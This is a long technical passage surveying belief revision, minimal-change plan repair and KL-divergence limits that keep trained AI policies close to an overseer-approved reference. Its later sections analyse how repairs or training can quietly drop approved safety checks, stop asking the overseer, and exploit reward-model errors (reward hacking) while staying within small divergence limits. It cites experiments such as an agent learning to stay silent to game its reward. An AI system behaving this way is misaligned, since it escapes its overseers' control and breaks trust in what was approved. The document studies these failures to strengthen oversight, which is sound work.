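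Another version of the maxim tells the agent to give up its least entrenched beliefs, the ones it would most readily abandon. In Grove's picture, a belief is more entrenched if the nearest world where it is false is farther away. Rott has a counterexample to this version too, and it fits the order of worlds in the station example. "Mary is at the station" is first false at distance 1, while "If Mary is at the station, the train is on time" is first false at distance 2, so the conditional is more entrenched. Together the two beliefs imply that the train is on time. When the agent learns that the train is late, it keeps the belief about Mary and drops the conditional, even though the conditional is more entrenched. This seems reasonable, and Rott blames the maxim rather than the theory.

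Some researchers have tried to save minimal change by applying it to the ordering of worlds. After each new piece of information, the agent moves as few worlds as it can. Rott objects that this goes wrong over several steps, and cites an example by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. An agent with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and finally that Fred is not a bird. It ends up with no opinion about Fred's colour. When it learned that Fred was red, the smallest change was to move only the worlds where Fred is a red bird to the front, so the worlds where he is not a bird stayed tied, whether or not he is red in them.

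Friedman and Halpern reply more constructively with a model in which the agent ranks whole histories of the world by plausibility. When the agent observes something, it discards the histories that the observation contradicts and keeps its ranking of the rest. They call this conditioning, as in probability theory, and show that revision and update are both forms of it with different starting assumptions. Revision assumes that the truth of each sentence stays fixed. Under update, it can change, and recent events are the more plausible explanation of a surprise. Minimal change then means keeping as much of the old ranking as the evidence permits, rather than as many beliefs as possible.

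Rott disputes the claim that minimal change explains the AGM theory. He takes no position on whether people or programs ought to change their beliefs as little as possible. *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence* (Schulte 2002) treats minimal change as a principle of rational choice and uses decision theory to compare versions of it.

### How the facts are written down

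The result of a revision can also depend on how the beliefs are written down. Nebel, Wölfl and Hué ask their students what happens to the lists {a, b} and {a ∧ b} when the agent learns that a is false. If the agent edits the list, it can keep b in the first case, but in the second it has to delete the only entry and loses b as well. AGM avoids this difference because both lists have the same consequences and so give the same belief set. But the belief set doesn't record which beliefs the agent started from and which it inferred.

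The choice of atoms matters even for belief sets, which is a problem for one of the most attractive repairs to the theory, an axiom that Rohit Parikh proposed in response to amnesic revision. Under this axiom, if the agent's beliefs divide into parts that share no atoms, information about one part must leave the others unchanged. News about the train would then not make the agent forget where Mary is, if its beliefs about the two are independent.

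Aravanis applies the same idea to update. He shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates don't guarantee the right answer in their own example. The postulates allow an ordering in which the closest change to "book on the table, magazine on the floor" is to swap the two, so the magazine can still end up on the table. If a version of Parikh's axiom is added, changing the book's position can't affect the atom for the magazine, so every operator that satisfies both the postulates and the axiom gives the right answer.

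However, this works only because the magazine's position has its own atom. The description could instead use the atoms "the book is on the table" and "the book and the magazine are in the same place", which also describe all four arrangements. If the book starts on the table and the magazine on the floor, the second atom is false. Under the axiom, it must stay false when the book is moved to the floor, so the magazine has to move to the table. The axiom therefore requires the mistake it was meant to prevent, and Winslett's measure leads to the same mistake.

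Boutilier's approach avoids this problem by deriving closeness from the events that could have caused the observation and how plausible each event is. For example, when a truck fails to arrive at a warehouse, the agent might consider a breakdown or snow on Route 1. If snow is more plausible, the agent also expects delays for other trucks on that route. In the room example, the event is the robot moving the book, which leaves the magazine where it is, whichever atoms describe the scene. Boutilier points out that planning programs already have descriptions of what events require and bring about, but the modeller still has to supply the right events and judge their plausibility.

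### Beliefs and intentions

Yoav Shoham extended this approach from beliefs to intentions. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) describes his "database perspective" as having a planner, a database of beliefs and a database of intentions. The intentions are commitments that the agent can add, delete or rearrange, as long as the whole remains consistent. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed a formal theory of such revisions in 2010.

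Beliefs and intentions have to fit together. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) treats the preconditions of intended actions as assumptions behind the intentions. The belief and intention databases are coherent as long as the agent can perform the intended actions with their preconditions holding.

Suppose a traveller intends to buy a train ticket on Monday, take the train to Boston on Tuesday and give a talk there on Wednesday. She then learns that no trains will run on Tuesday. She has to drop the intention to take the train, because its precondition can't hold. She can keep the intention to give the talk if she might still reach Boston some other way. She can also keep the intention to buy the ticket, although the ticket is now useless, because coherence requires only that she can carry out her intentions, even if they no longer serve a purpose.

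Research in this line also distinguishes strong beliefs, which don't depend on the agent's intentions, from weak beliefs, which assume the agent will carry out those intentions. The traveller's belief that trains run on Tuesday is strong, and her belief that she will be in Boston on Tuesday night is weak. A change in strong beliefs can force her to drop intentions, but dropping an intention changes only weak beliefs. If she simply decided to stay at home, she would stop expecting to be in Boston but would have no reason to change her mind about the trains.

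Sometimes the agent can carry out either of two intentions but not both. If the traveller learns that she has only one free day this week, she has to choose between the talk in Boston and a visit to her parents. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* proves a counterpart to the theorem about orderings of worlds, in which an ordering determines the new beliefs and a separate selection function determines which intentions the agent keeps. Someone still has to specify in that function whether the talk or the visit matters more.

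## Whether a close repair keeps what was approved

In belief revision, the rule of changing as little as possible still leaves someone to decide which beliefs and intentions matter most. An instruction to repair a plan with minimal change leaves the same gap, and a claim about closeness has to fill it: if a repair is close to an approved plan, it keeps the approved properties. For an approved property Φ and a distance limit k, the claim is

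if π has Φ and D(π, π′) ≤ k, then π′ has Φ.

It is true for some properties and false for others.

### The three server repairs

Suppose the overseer approved the migration because a trusted copy of the data exists at every moment. The old copy is trusted from the start, and the new one is trusted once it passes its check. In the model, this means every state must contain *old* or *verified*. The approved plan meets this condition because it verifies the new copy before deleting the old one.

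| Repair | Action distance | When no trusted copy exists | Keeps the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: copy, switch, delete, verify | 0 | between the deletion and the check | no |
| R2: copy, switch, delete | 1 | from the deletion onwards | no |
| R3: copy, attach extra disk, verify, switch, delete | 1 | never | yes |

R1 is the closest repair, but it does not keep what the overseer approved, because it checks the new copy only after the old data is gone. If the copy is corrupt, the executor cannot make another. R3 checks the copy while the old data still exists, so the executor can copy it again, and R2 never checks it. The planning model does not capture these differences, because its verify action always succeeds and all three repairs reach the goal. The overseer wanted the check because the copy might be corrupt, which the model does not allow for.

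Edit distance moves R1 to last place but ties R2 with R3. Comparing visited states favours R3, but it stops doing so once someone adds a fact about the disk to the model.

A distant plan can also keep the property. A migration that uses different commands for copying, checking, switching and deleting shares no action with the approved plan, so its distance is 8. As long as it checks before it deletes, a trusted copy exists throughout.

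### What a limit on changes guarantees

Closeness gives its clearest guarantee for cost. Suppose a repair inserts at most k actions, and every action has a fixed cost between 0 and c. Dropping actions can't raise the total and reordering them doesn't affect it, so

cost(π′) ≤ cost(π) + k·c.

If the approved plan costs 70, the budget is 100 and no action costs more than 10, any repair with up to three insertions stays within the budget. If the plan costs 95, a single insertion can exceed the budget. The same bound applies to anything that adds up action by action, such as battery use, or time when the steps run one after another. It fails if the cost of an action depends on when it happens. For example, moving a taxi ride into rush hour can make the trip more expensive without changing any action.

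If the approved plan contains no forbidden action, a repair that only drops or reorders steps can't contain one either, because all its actions come from the approved plan. Inserting even one step can introduce one. The guarantee therefore covers R1 and R2 but not R3, which adds a disk the overseer never considered. If company rules forbid new hardware on that server, R3 breaks them, even though it keeps a trusted copy. Insertions can't remove an action the rules require, but a single deletion can.

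Rules about order are easier to break. "No deletion before verification" fails if the repair drops the verification, inserts an early deletion or swaps the two. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) gives a factory example in which one part must move before another. The unsafe plan lets the second part move as soon as a robot has picked it up. Also requiring the first part to move beforehand would satisfy the rule. The safe and unsafe plans would then contain the same actions, so the distance between them would be 0.

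If a repair keeps every approved step in its approved order and adds no deletions, as R3 does, the same verification is guaranteed to come before the first deletion. But an inserted step could alter the new copy after it is verified. The deletion would still follow the verification, as the rule requires, even though nobody had checked the data that remains.

A single change can also violate a condition that must hold in every state. Suppose the first step of a 50-step maintenance plan turns on a firewall that should stay on until the end. If that step fails and no later step formally requires the firewall, the closest repair may drop the failed step. The repaired plan is at distance 1 from the approved one, but it leaves the server exposed during the remaining 49 steps.

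A repair can cause a step to leak information without changing that step. Suppose an agent plans to compile a sales report and email it to an outside auditor, and customers' names must not leave the company. If a repair inserts a step that adds a customer table to the report, the unchanged email step now sends the names. Dropping a step that removes names would have the same result. *SPA* (2026), a security system for language-model agents, works out the relevant flows before execution, which is possible because its plans state every data dependency. When a tool fails, the system ends the run instead of trying to repair the plan. An executor that did repair such plans would have to analyse the flows again from the first changed step to the end.

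| Approved property | Drop a step | Insert a step | Reorder steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, with fixed action costs | cannot rise | rises by at most c | stays the same |
| No forbidden action | holds | can fail | holds |
| Every required action present | can fail | holds | holds |
| Rule about order | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| Condition on every state | can fail | can fail | can fail |
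| Information flow | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The action distance ignores order, so if a property can differ between two orderings of the same actions, no limit on this distance protects it, not even a limit of zero. An edit distance of zero does fix the order, but the executor is looking for a repair because the world has changed, and the same plan can have different effects in a changed world. For example, if someone alters the new copy after it has been checked, an executor that follows the approved plan exactly still deletes the only trusted copy.

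### Drift over several repairs

A plan may fail more than once. If each repair is within distance d of the plan before it, the distances add up:

D(π₀, πₙ) ≤ D(π₀, π₁) + … + D(πₙ₋₁, πₙ) ≤ n·d.

After n repairs of distance d each, the total distance from the approved plan can reach n·d. Suppose a plan has ten different actions and each repair replaces one of the original actions with a new one, for a distance of 2. After ten repairs, the distance is 20 and none of the approved actions remain. An executor with a limit of 2 per repair would never have had to ask for approval again, but a limit of 6 from the approved plan would have stopped it at the fourth replacement.

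Repeated repairs also weaken the cost guarantee. In the earlier budget example, three repairs with one insertion each can use up the 30 spare units, and a fourth repair of the same size can then exceed the budget.

The executor should therefore compare the whole new plan, including the steps it has already carried out, with the approved plan. If it compared only the remaining steps, it could replace three actions, perform them, and then replace more without the first three counting as changes. A new plan should become the baseline only after the overseer has reviewed all of it. An overseer who sees only the latest change can approve ten one-step changes in a row and end up with a plan that no longer resembles the original.

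Repeated edits don't reliably improve a plan. *GAVEL* (2026), a planning system for robots, therefore keeps the best earlier candidate and stops editing when a change leads back to a plan it has already considered. Most repair experiments disrupt each plan only once, so there is little evidence on how far approved plans drift in practice over repeated repairs, or how often they lose an approved property.

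### Typical repairs and chosen repairs

Even if most close repairs are harmless, the executor may not pick a typical one. Suppose 100 working repairs are within the limit and three of them skip a safety check. An executor that chooses at random skips the check 3% of the time. One that chooses the fastest repair will probably skip it every time, because checking takes time and the goal doesn't require it.

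The server example shows the same effect. With a limit of 1, all three repairs are allowed. After the copy, R2 has two steps left, R1 has three and R3 has four, so an executor that minimizes the remaining steps picks R2. Safety steps often take time or money, so optimizing for either favors removing any that the goal doesn't need. If every permitted change saves something, the optimizer will also make as many changes as the limit allows.

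A worst-case guarantee, like the bound on cost, holds whichever repair the executor chooses, but an average over random repairs does not apply to those an optimizer chooses. No experiment on plan repair seems to have compared the approved properties lost in random repairs with those lost in optimized ones. The nearest evidence comes from warehouse tests by Talamadupula and colleagues, in which the method that preserved actions generally broke the most commitments. That planner's objective did not reward breaking commitments, so the tests probably understate how many an optimizer would break if its objective did.

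### What closeness is good for

A close repair leaves less to review. Talamadupula and colleagues note that, besides having to explain the changes to a supervisor, the executor can need extra simulation before relying on a new plan, because the planner may have worked with an incomplete model. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) defends minimal edits to an agent's written reasoning on similar grounds. Rewriting everything would break the connection between a criticism and its correction, whereas a local edit leaves the unaffected steps unchanged and open to audit. The paper also warns that correcting one error can expose others, and its method repeats the audit until it finds none.

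The saving in review time shrinks when many steps depend on the changed one, and it has been argued for but not yet measured. Talamadupula and colleagues counted the differences between plans but did not time the people who review them. Savings in computation have better support. *SAGE* (2026) describes a planner that checks each action's preconditions and, after a failure, rewrites only the rest of the affected subtask. In tests with failures injected during execution, it recovered as reliably as methods that rewrote the whole plan, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model.

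The best argument for closeness is that it may protect properties that nobody wrote down, since no explicit check can cover those. Suppose an unwritten property depends on three steps of a 50-step plan. If a repair changes two steps at random, the chance that it leaves all three alone is

(47/50)·(46/49) ≈ 88%.

If a new plan changes 40 steps at random, the chance is about 0.6%. The difference between the two figures is large, although changing one of the three steps may not destroy the property, and inserting a step can destroy it even if all three stay the same. But both figures assume that the changes are random. An optimizer that tries to save time will drop one of those three steps if doing so makes the plan faster.

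A test of this argument would need properties that the experimenters know but the repair program isn't given. The trials by Babli and colleagues nearly meet this condition, because agent A repaired its plan without a list of what agent B needed from it. Keeping A's booked resources helped B, but keeping A's actions did not, so staying close to the original plan can protect something unstated if the measure of closeness counts the right things. No comparable test seems to exist for a human overseer's unstated reasons.

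A close repair should also surprise people less, but the number of changed actions is a crude measure of surprise. For example, a passenger will certainly notice being driven to a different airport, but may not notice five changed turns on the way to the original one.

### Recording the reasons for each step

An executor could try to preserve the reasons for the steps rather than the steps. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, set out the theory behind PRIAR, the program whose claim to minimal change Nebel and Koehler disputed. PRIAR stores each plan together with an explanation of why it works, which Kambhampati and Hendler call its validation structure. Each entry, or validation, has four parts:

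⟨E, s, C, d⟩: effect E of step s satisfies condition C of step d.

PRIAR's causal links record the effect and the condition separately. For example, the fact "B equals 10" can support the condition "B is greater than 7". If B turns out to be 8, the old fact no longer holds, but PRIAR can use the new fact to support the same condition and leave the plan unchanged.

Three things can go wrong with the structure. A validation is missing if a condition or goal has no support. It is failing if its source no longer produces the effect, or if another step might undo the effect before the destination uses it. It is unnecessary if no chain of validations leads from its destination to a goal.

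PRIAR removes unnecessary validations, along with any steps that served only to supply them, and adds tasks to supply missing ones. When a validation fails, PRIAR has the planner try to make the condition true again if any action could do so. Otherwise, it removes the part of the plan that relied on the condition and looks for another method. In one example, PRIAR adapts a plan for a tower of six blocks to a tower of five objects with a pyramid on top. It drops the step that placed a block on the sixth block, and another step whose result is already true. The old method for placing the top object worked only for blocks, and no action turns a pyramid into a block, so PRIAR keeps the goal of putting the pyramid on top and plans it again.

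When PRIAR has several ways to fill a gap, it prefers the one it expects to disturb the remaining validations least. *Mapping and Retrieval During Plan Reuse* (Kambhampati, 1990) also uses this kind of measure to choose which old plan to adapt. The measure is in effect a plan distance that counts disturbed validations instead of changed actions.

For the server, the result depends on whether the record includes the right reason. In the original model, two links lead into the verification and none leads out, so both count as unnecessary, and the approved plan was already faulty by Kambhampati and Hendler's definition. R1 and R3 have the same fault. Of the three repairs, only R2 has a recorded purpose for every step. A record of reasons can therefore be worse than no record if it omits the reason that mattered.

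Suppose the overseer makes *verified* a precondition of the deletion, the change that made Resa return R3. The plan gains the validation ⟨verified, verify, verified, delete⟩, and a chain leads from the verification through the deletion to the goal. PRIAR also arrives at R3. Its rule adds a task that restores the scratch space before the verification, and because the deletion must now come after the verification, the planner attaches the disk. The new validation must also hold from the verification until the deletion. If the model includes an action that alters the new copy and makes *verified* false, PRIAR will detect a conflict when a repair inserts that action between the verification and the deletion. The plain rule about order did not detect this conflict.

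A simpler record gives part of this protection. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* describes a system that stores only causal links and the order of steps. An order constraint "verify before delete" would exclude R1 but not R2, because a constraint between two steps no longer applies once one of them is removed.

Kambhampati and Hendler say that their repairs are correct only relative to the planner's own model. They also discuss plans that have to satisfy outside specialists, such as programs that analyse the design of a machine part. The planner then has to keep track of constraints that the specialists impose without stating them, a problem Kambhampati and Hendler left to further work. An overseer is much like such a specialist, since an overseer may also have constraints that the planner was never told about.

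A recent experiment shows that recorded reasons can help. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then by rating, and the user now wants to be near the airport. The rating step's result is now useless because the step filtered hotels from the wrong part of town, even though the rating requirement has not changed and the step looks fine by itself. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement can always avoid stale results while keeping the work to a minimum. The same limitation applies to an overseer who reviews only the changed lines of a plan.

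Chowdhury's agents record which of the user's requirements each step relied on. After a change, the system follows these records through the plan and keeps a step's result only if neither that step nor any earlier step it uses depends on the changed requirement. In 1,080 travel-planning cases, this rule was always correct and cost 43% less than starting again. Keeping every old result was correct in 67% of cases and failed in all 360 where the user's preferences changed. These cases were artificial, and the program that generated them recorded every dependency, which real agents may not do.

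Chowdhury suggests treating a step with unrecorded dependencies as if it depended on everything, which avoids stale results but repeats more work. An overseer could adopt a similar default for steps whose purpose is unrecorded. The executor would assume that the approval depended on the step, and ask before dropping or moving it. PRIAR's definition makes the opposite assumption. Under the cautious default, the executor would have to ask before choosing R1 or R2, even if no one recorded why the verification was there.

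### A limit or a tie-breaker

An overseer can accept any working repair within distance k of the approved plan. Alternatively, the executor can discard every repair that fails an explicit check, then choose the closest remaining one.

For the server, a distance limit of 1 accepts all three repairs. A limit of 0 accepts only R1 and so rejects R3, the only repair that keeps a trusted copy. The alternative is to check first that every state contains *old* or *verified*, and only R3 passes. If moving the data to a third server also passed, the executor would choose R3 because it is the smaller change. If there is no extra disk for R3 and no other repair passes, the executor stops and asks.

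Distance used this way can also be approximate. If an executor misses the closest repair, it changes the plan somewhat more than necessary, but the repair it finds still passes the checks. Minimizing a weighted sum of violations and distance is less safe, because a large enough weight on distance can outweigh a violation. *Verify Before You Commit* uses such a sum when it edits an agent's reasoning, but only the repeated audits afterwards ensure that no known violation remains.

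The tie-breaker still matters for anything the checks omit. If the overseer forgets the check about copies, choosing the smallest action distance returns R1. A measure that counts dropped steps and broken orderings would still return R3, because R3 keeps all four approved steps in their approved order. That measure ignores insertions, so it should be paired with a check on which new actions the executor may add. A limit on changes is also useful. If even the closest acceptable repair changes more than three actions, the executor should show it to the overseer before carrying it out.

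Parts of this arrangement already exist for language-model agents. *Soteria* (2026) writes approval conditions as logical formulas over the record of an agent's tool calls. A language model drafts the first set from ordinary documents, such as an airline's cancellation policy, so a condition missing from those documents will probably be missing from the formulas too. GAVEL checks a robot's plan against its goal and safety constraints, then edits the plan according to the faults it finds. For instance, if an object is inside a closed container, the program adds steps to go to the container and open it.

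*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, describes combining such checks with minimal repair as an open problem. When a plan violates a rule, almost all the enforcement systems in the survey block the action, record the violation and continue, or abort the task. One replaces the offending tool call with a permitted one. None produces a new stretch of plan that satisfies all the constraints and still leads to the goal. According to the survey, this is because repair programs need formal plans, while language models usually plan in ordinary language, so someone has to build a reliable translation in both directions.

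## Keeping a learned policy close to an approved one

The plans discussed so far are lists or trees of actions that an overseer can read. Many systems instead act on a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. An overseer can't read such a policy step by step, but can test it and approve it based on the results. Further training changes the probabilities. To keep the new policy close to the approved one, developers usually limit or penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two.

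### KL divergence

Suppose a policy for migrating servers has copied the data and can now either verify the copy or skip the check. The approved policy π₀ skips the check 1% of the time. The KL divergence of a new policy π from π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a)·ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

For each action a, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes it, then averages these values using the new policy's probabilities. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. If the new policy skips the check 10% of the time, the result is

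0.9·ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats.

| How often the new policy skips the check | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 3.6% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.61 |
| Always | 4.61 |

Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. In the 10% case, KL(π‖π₀) is 0.14, while KL(π₀‖π) is 0.07. KL(π‖π₀) is infinite if the new policy ever does something that the approved policy never does.

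### Small steps from the previous policy

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. It estimates the value of each action from data collected with its current policy, and these estimates become unreliable when the policy changes a lot. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the current and new policies in any state. The constant is so large that a program using it would change its policy very little at each update. Their method, TRPO, therefore maximizes the estimated improvement within a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over states, is within a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.01 nats per update, simulated robots learned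 to swim, hop and walk.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simpler method, PPO. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. The program therefore gains nothing by raising a good action's probability more than 20% in one update, although nothing forbids a larger change. On seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, clipping scored 0.82 on average. The best KL penalty scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39.

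TRPO and PPO both measure change from the policy just before the update, so the reference point moves each time. If every update can change the server policy by 0.01 nats, the policy can go from skipping the check 1% of the time to skipping it 99% of the time in about 20 updates. The 20 changes add up to 0.2 nats, but the final policy is 4.5 nats from the original. This is worse than the drift in repeated plan repairs, where the total distance is at most the sum of the individual distances. KL divergence lacks this property because it grows with the square of the change when changes are small. Clipping also allows drift, since 25 successive increases of 20% take a probability from 1% to 95%.

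### A penalty for leaving a fixed reference

An overseer approves one particular policy, so a limit meant to preserve the approval has to measure change from that policy. Training from human feedback can do this. People compare several responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave each response y to a prompt x the reward

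R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the language model before this training, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. On average, the last term equals β times the KL divergence over the whole response. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. They could also adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. In one experiment, the target was 8 nats for 24-token responses.

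A training program can use this KL penalty together with PPO's clipping. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the penalty's reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, while the "old" policy used for clipping changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that programs usually spread the penalty over the response's tokens and give the reward model's score at the end.

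A formula gives the policy with the highest penalized reward. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) derives it by varying the probability of each response while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. At the optimum, r − β·ln(π/π₀) has the same value for every response to a prompt, since otherwise shifting some probability to a response with a higher value would increase the total. Solving for π gives

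π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with its probabilities tilted toward high-reward responses.

Suppose that skipping the server check saves time and so earns one extra unit of reward. The optimal policy then has exp(1/β) times the approved policy's odds of skipping. If the approved policy skips the check 1% of the time, the optimal policy skips it 7% of the time with β at 0.5, 60% with β at 0.2, and 99.6% with β at 0.1. The penalty protects the check less well when skipping it earns more reward.

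### What a KL limit guarantees

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 when KL is limited to 0.02 nats. If the approved policy keeps a trusted copy of the data throughout 99% of its runs, the new policy must do so in at least 89%. The exact limit is tighter for a rare event. In the table, a limit of 0.02 nats lets the policy skip the check in at most 3.6% of runs, while Pinsker's inequality would allow 11%.

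A limit of a few nats guarantees much less, and from 2 nats upwards Pinsker's inequality rules out nothing. If an event has probability p under the reference policy, making it certain requires a divergence of only ln(1/p) nats. The new policy drops every run without the event and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. For an event that happens in 1% of runs, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Under a limit of 8 nats, any behaviour that the reference policy shows about once in 3,000 runs, even a harmful one, can occur in every run of the new policy.

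Removing a rare precaution moves the policy even less. If the approved policy stops to ask the overseer in 1% of runs, a policy that never asks is only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats away, which is about TRPO's limit for a single update.

To interpret these figures, we need to know whether the allowance is per token or per episode (a whole run or response). The KL divergence of an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An allowance of 0.02 nats per token therefore comes to 5.1 nats over 256 tokens, enough to raise a behaviour's probability from 1% to certainty. The guarantee of at most 0.1 then applies to the choice of the next token but not to the outcome of the episode. Deleting unverified data is an outcome of the episode, so the overseer needs to limit the episode's total divergence.

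### Over-optimizing an imperfect reward

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimizes it too hard. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As policies trained against a small model moved away from their starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold score in reinforcement learning roughly followed

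d·(a − b·ln d),

where the constants a and b depend on the reward model.

A KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on this curve, but it did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. In these experiments it worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings. They also tested a method that generates many responses and picks the highest-scoring one. With this method, the gold score rose and then fell at much smaller KL divergences than in reinforcement learning. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose for another.

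Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a tiny limit on KL divergence from the reference policy fails in some cases. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet their true value is no higher than the reference's.

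For example, suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a response whose error is at least 1,000. Raising that chance to 1% increases the average reward by about 10 and the KL divergence from the reference policy by 0.15 nats. If the chance of an error of a million is 10⁻¹⁸, raising it to one in 100,000 gives the same increase in reward but adds only 0.0003 nats, because a larger error can occur less often and still raise the average by the same amount.

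The result is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The best policy's true value then grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a language model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for responses with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

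This experiment did not find the failure that the theorem describes. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist near the reference, not that training will find them. An upper limit on the reward rules such policies out. But light tails do not guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall in ordinary training, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that are not independent of quality.

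### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

The reference policy may be less trustworthy than it seems. A language model learns to predict text by people, so it only approximates how they would act. Suppose careful engineers never delete unverified data, but a model trained on their records assigns this a 1% probability because the records are too few to rule it out. The engineers' policy has a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats from the model. A new policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite one from the engineers' policy.

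*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result about an idealized predictor, which considers every program that could explain the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such program is "the person acts normally until event E, then maximizes the reward". If E has never happened, the data fit this program as well as they fit "the person acts normally". The program is only slightly longer if E and the reward are simple to describe, so the predictor still gives it some weight. Once E happens, a new policy can switch to maximizing the reward while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor below a limit that doesn't depend on how safe the people were. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

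Their experiment used a language model, Mixtral, as the reference policy. The trained agent played a teacher, Mixtral also played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each episode had 256 tokens and a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which earned a steady neutral reward. The first few silent turns used much of the allowance, but further silence was predictable and used little. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. Another language model preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and in 85% with the 10-nat agent.

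Longer episodes with the same total allowance had a lower KL divergence per token, but the agent was silent just as often as in shorter episodes when the allowance was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the amount per token. The experiment shows how a policy can use a small allowance to switch to a simple behaviour and stay there, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, since Mixtral is far from an ideal predictor and silence is a mild failure.

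A proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted person. The leftover probability becomes the chance of asking for help. If one of the models is correct, a policy that stays within a set distance of this reference also stays within that distance of the trusted person. No one yet knows how to compute the reference for large models, and it may ask for help often at first.

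### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, simulate a policy that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The policy's reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in each action, but over many doses the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average change per action can miss this. (A limit on the total for the episode would also limit the change in glucose levels, because the patients respond to insulin in the same way under both policies.)

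Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 under the new policy, where μ and μ₀ are the new and old frequencies. Raising a behaviour's frequency from 1% to 100% gives a χ² divergence of 99, compared with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

This penalty comes with a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of c with the true reward under the reference policy. If we measure the gains in both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, then

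true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)) / c.

If c is 0.8, the measured gain is 1 and the χ² divergence is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give such a guarantee in general.

The table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

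| Simulation | Reference policy | Trained without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Robot watering plants | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

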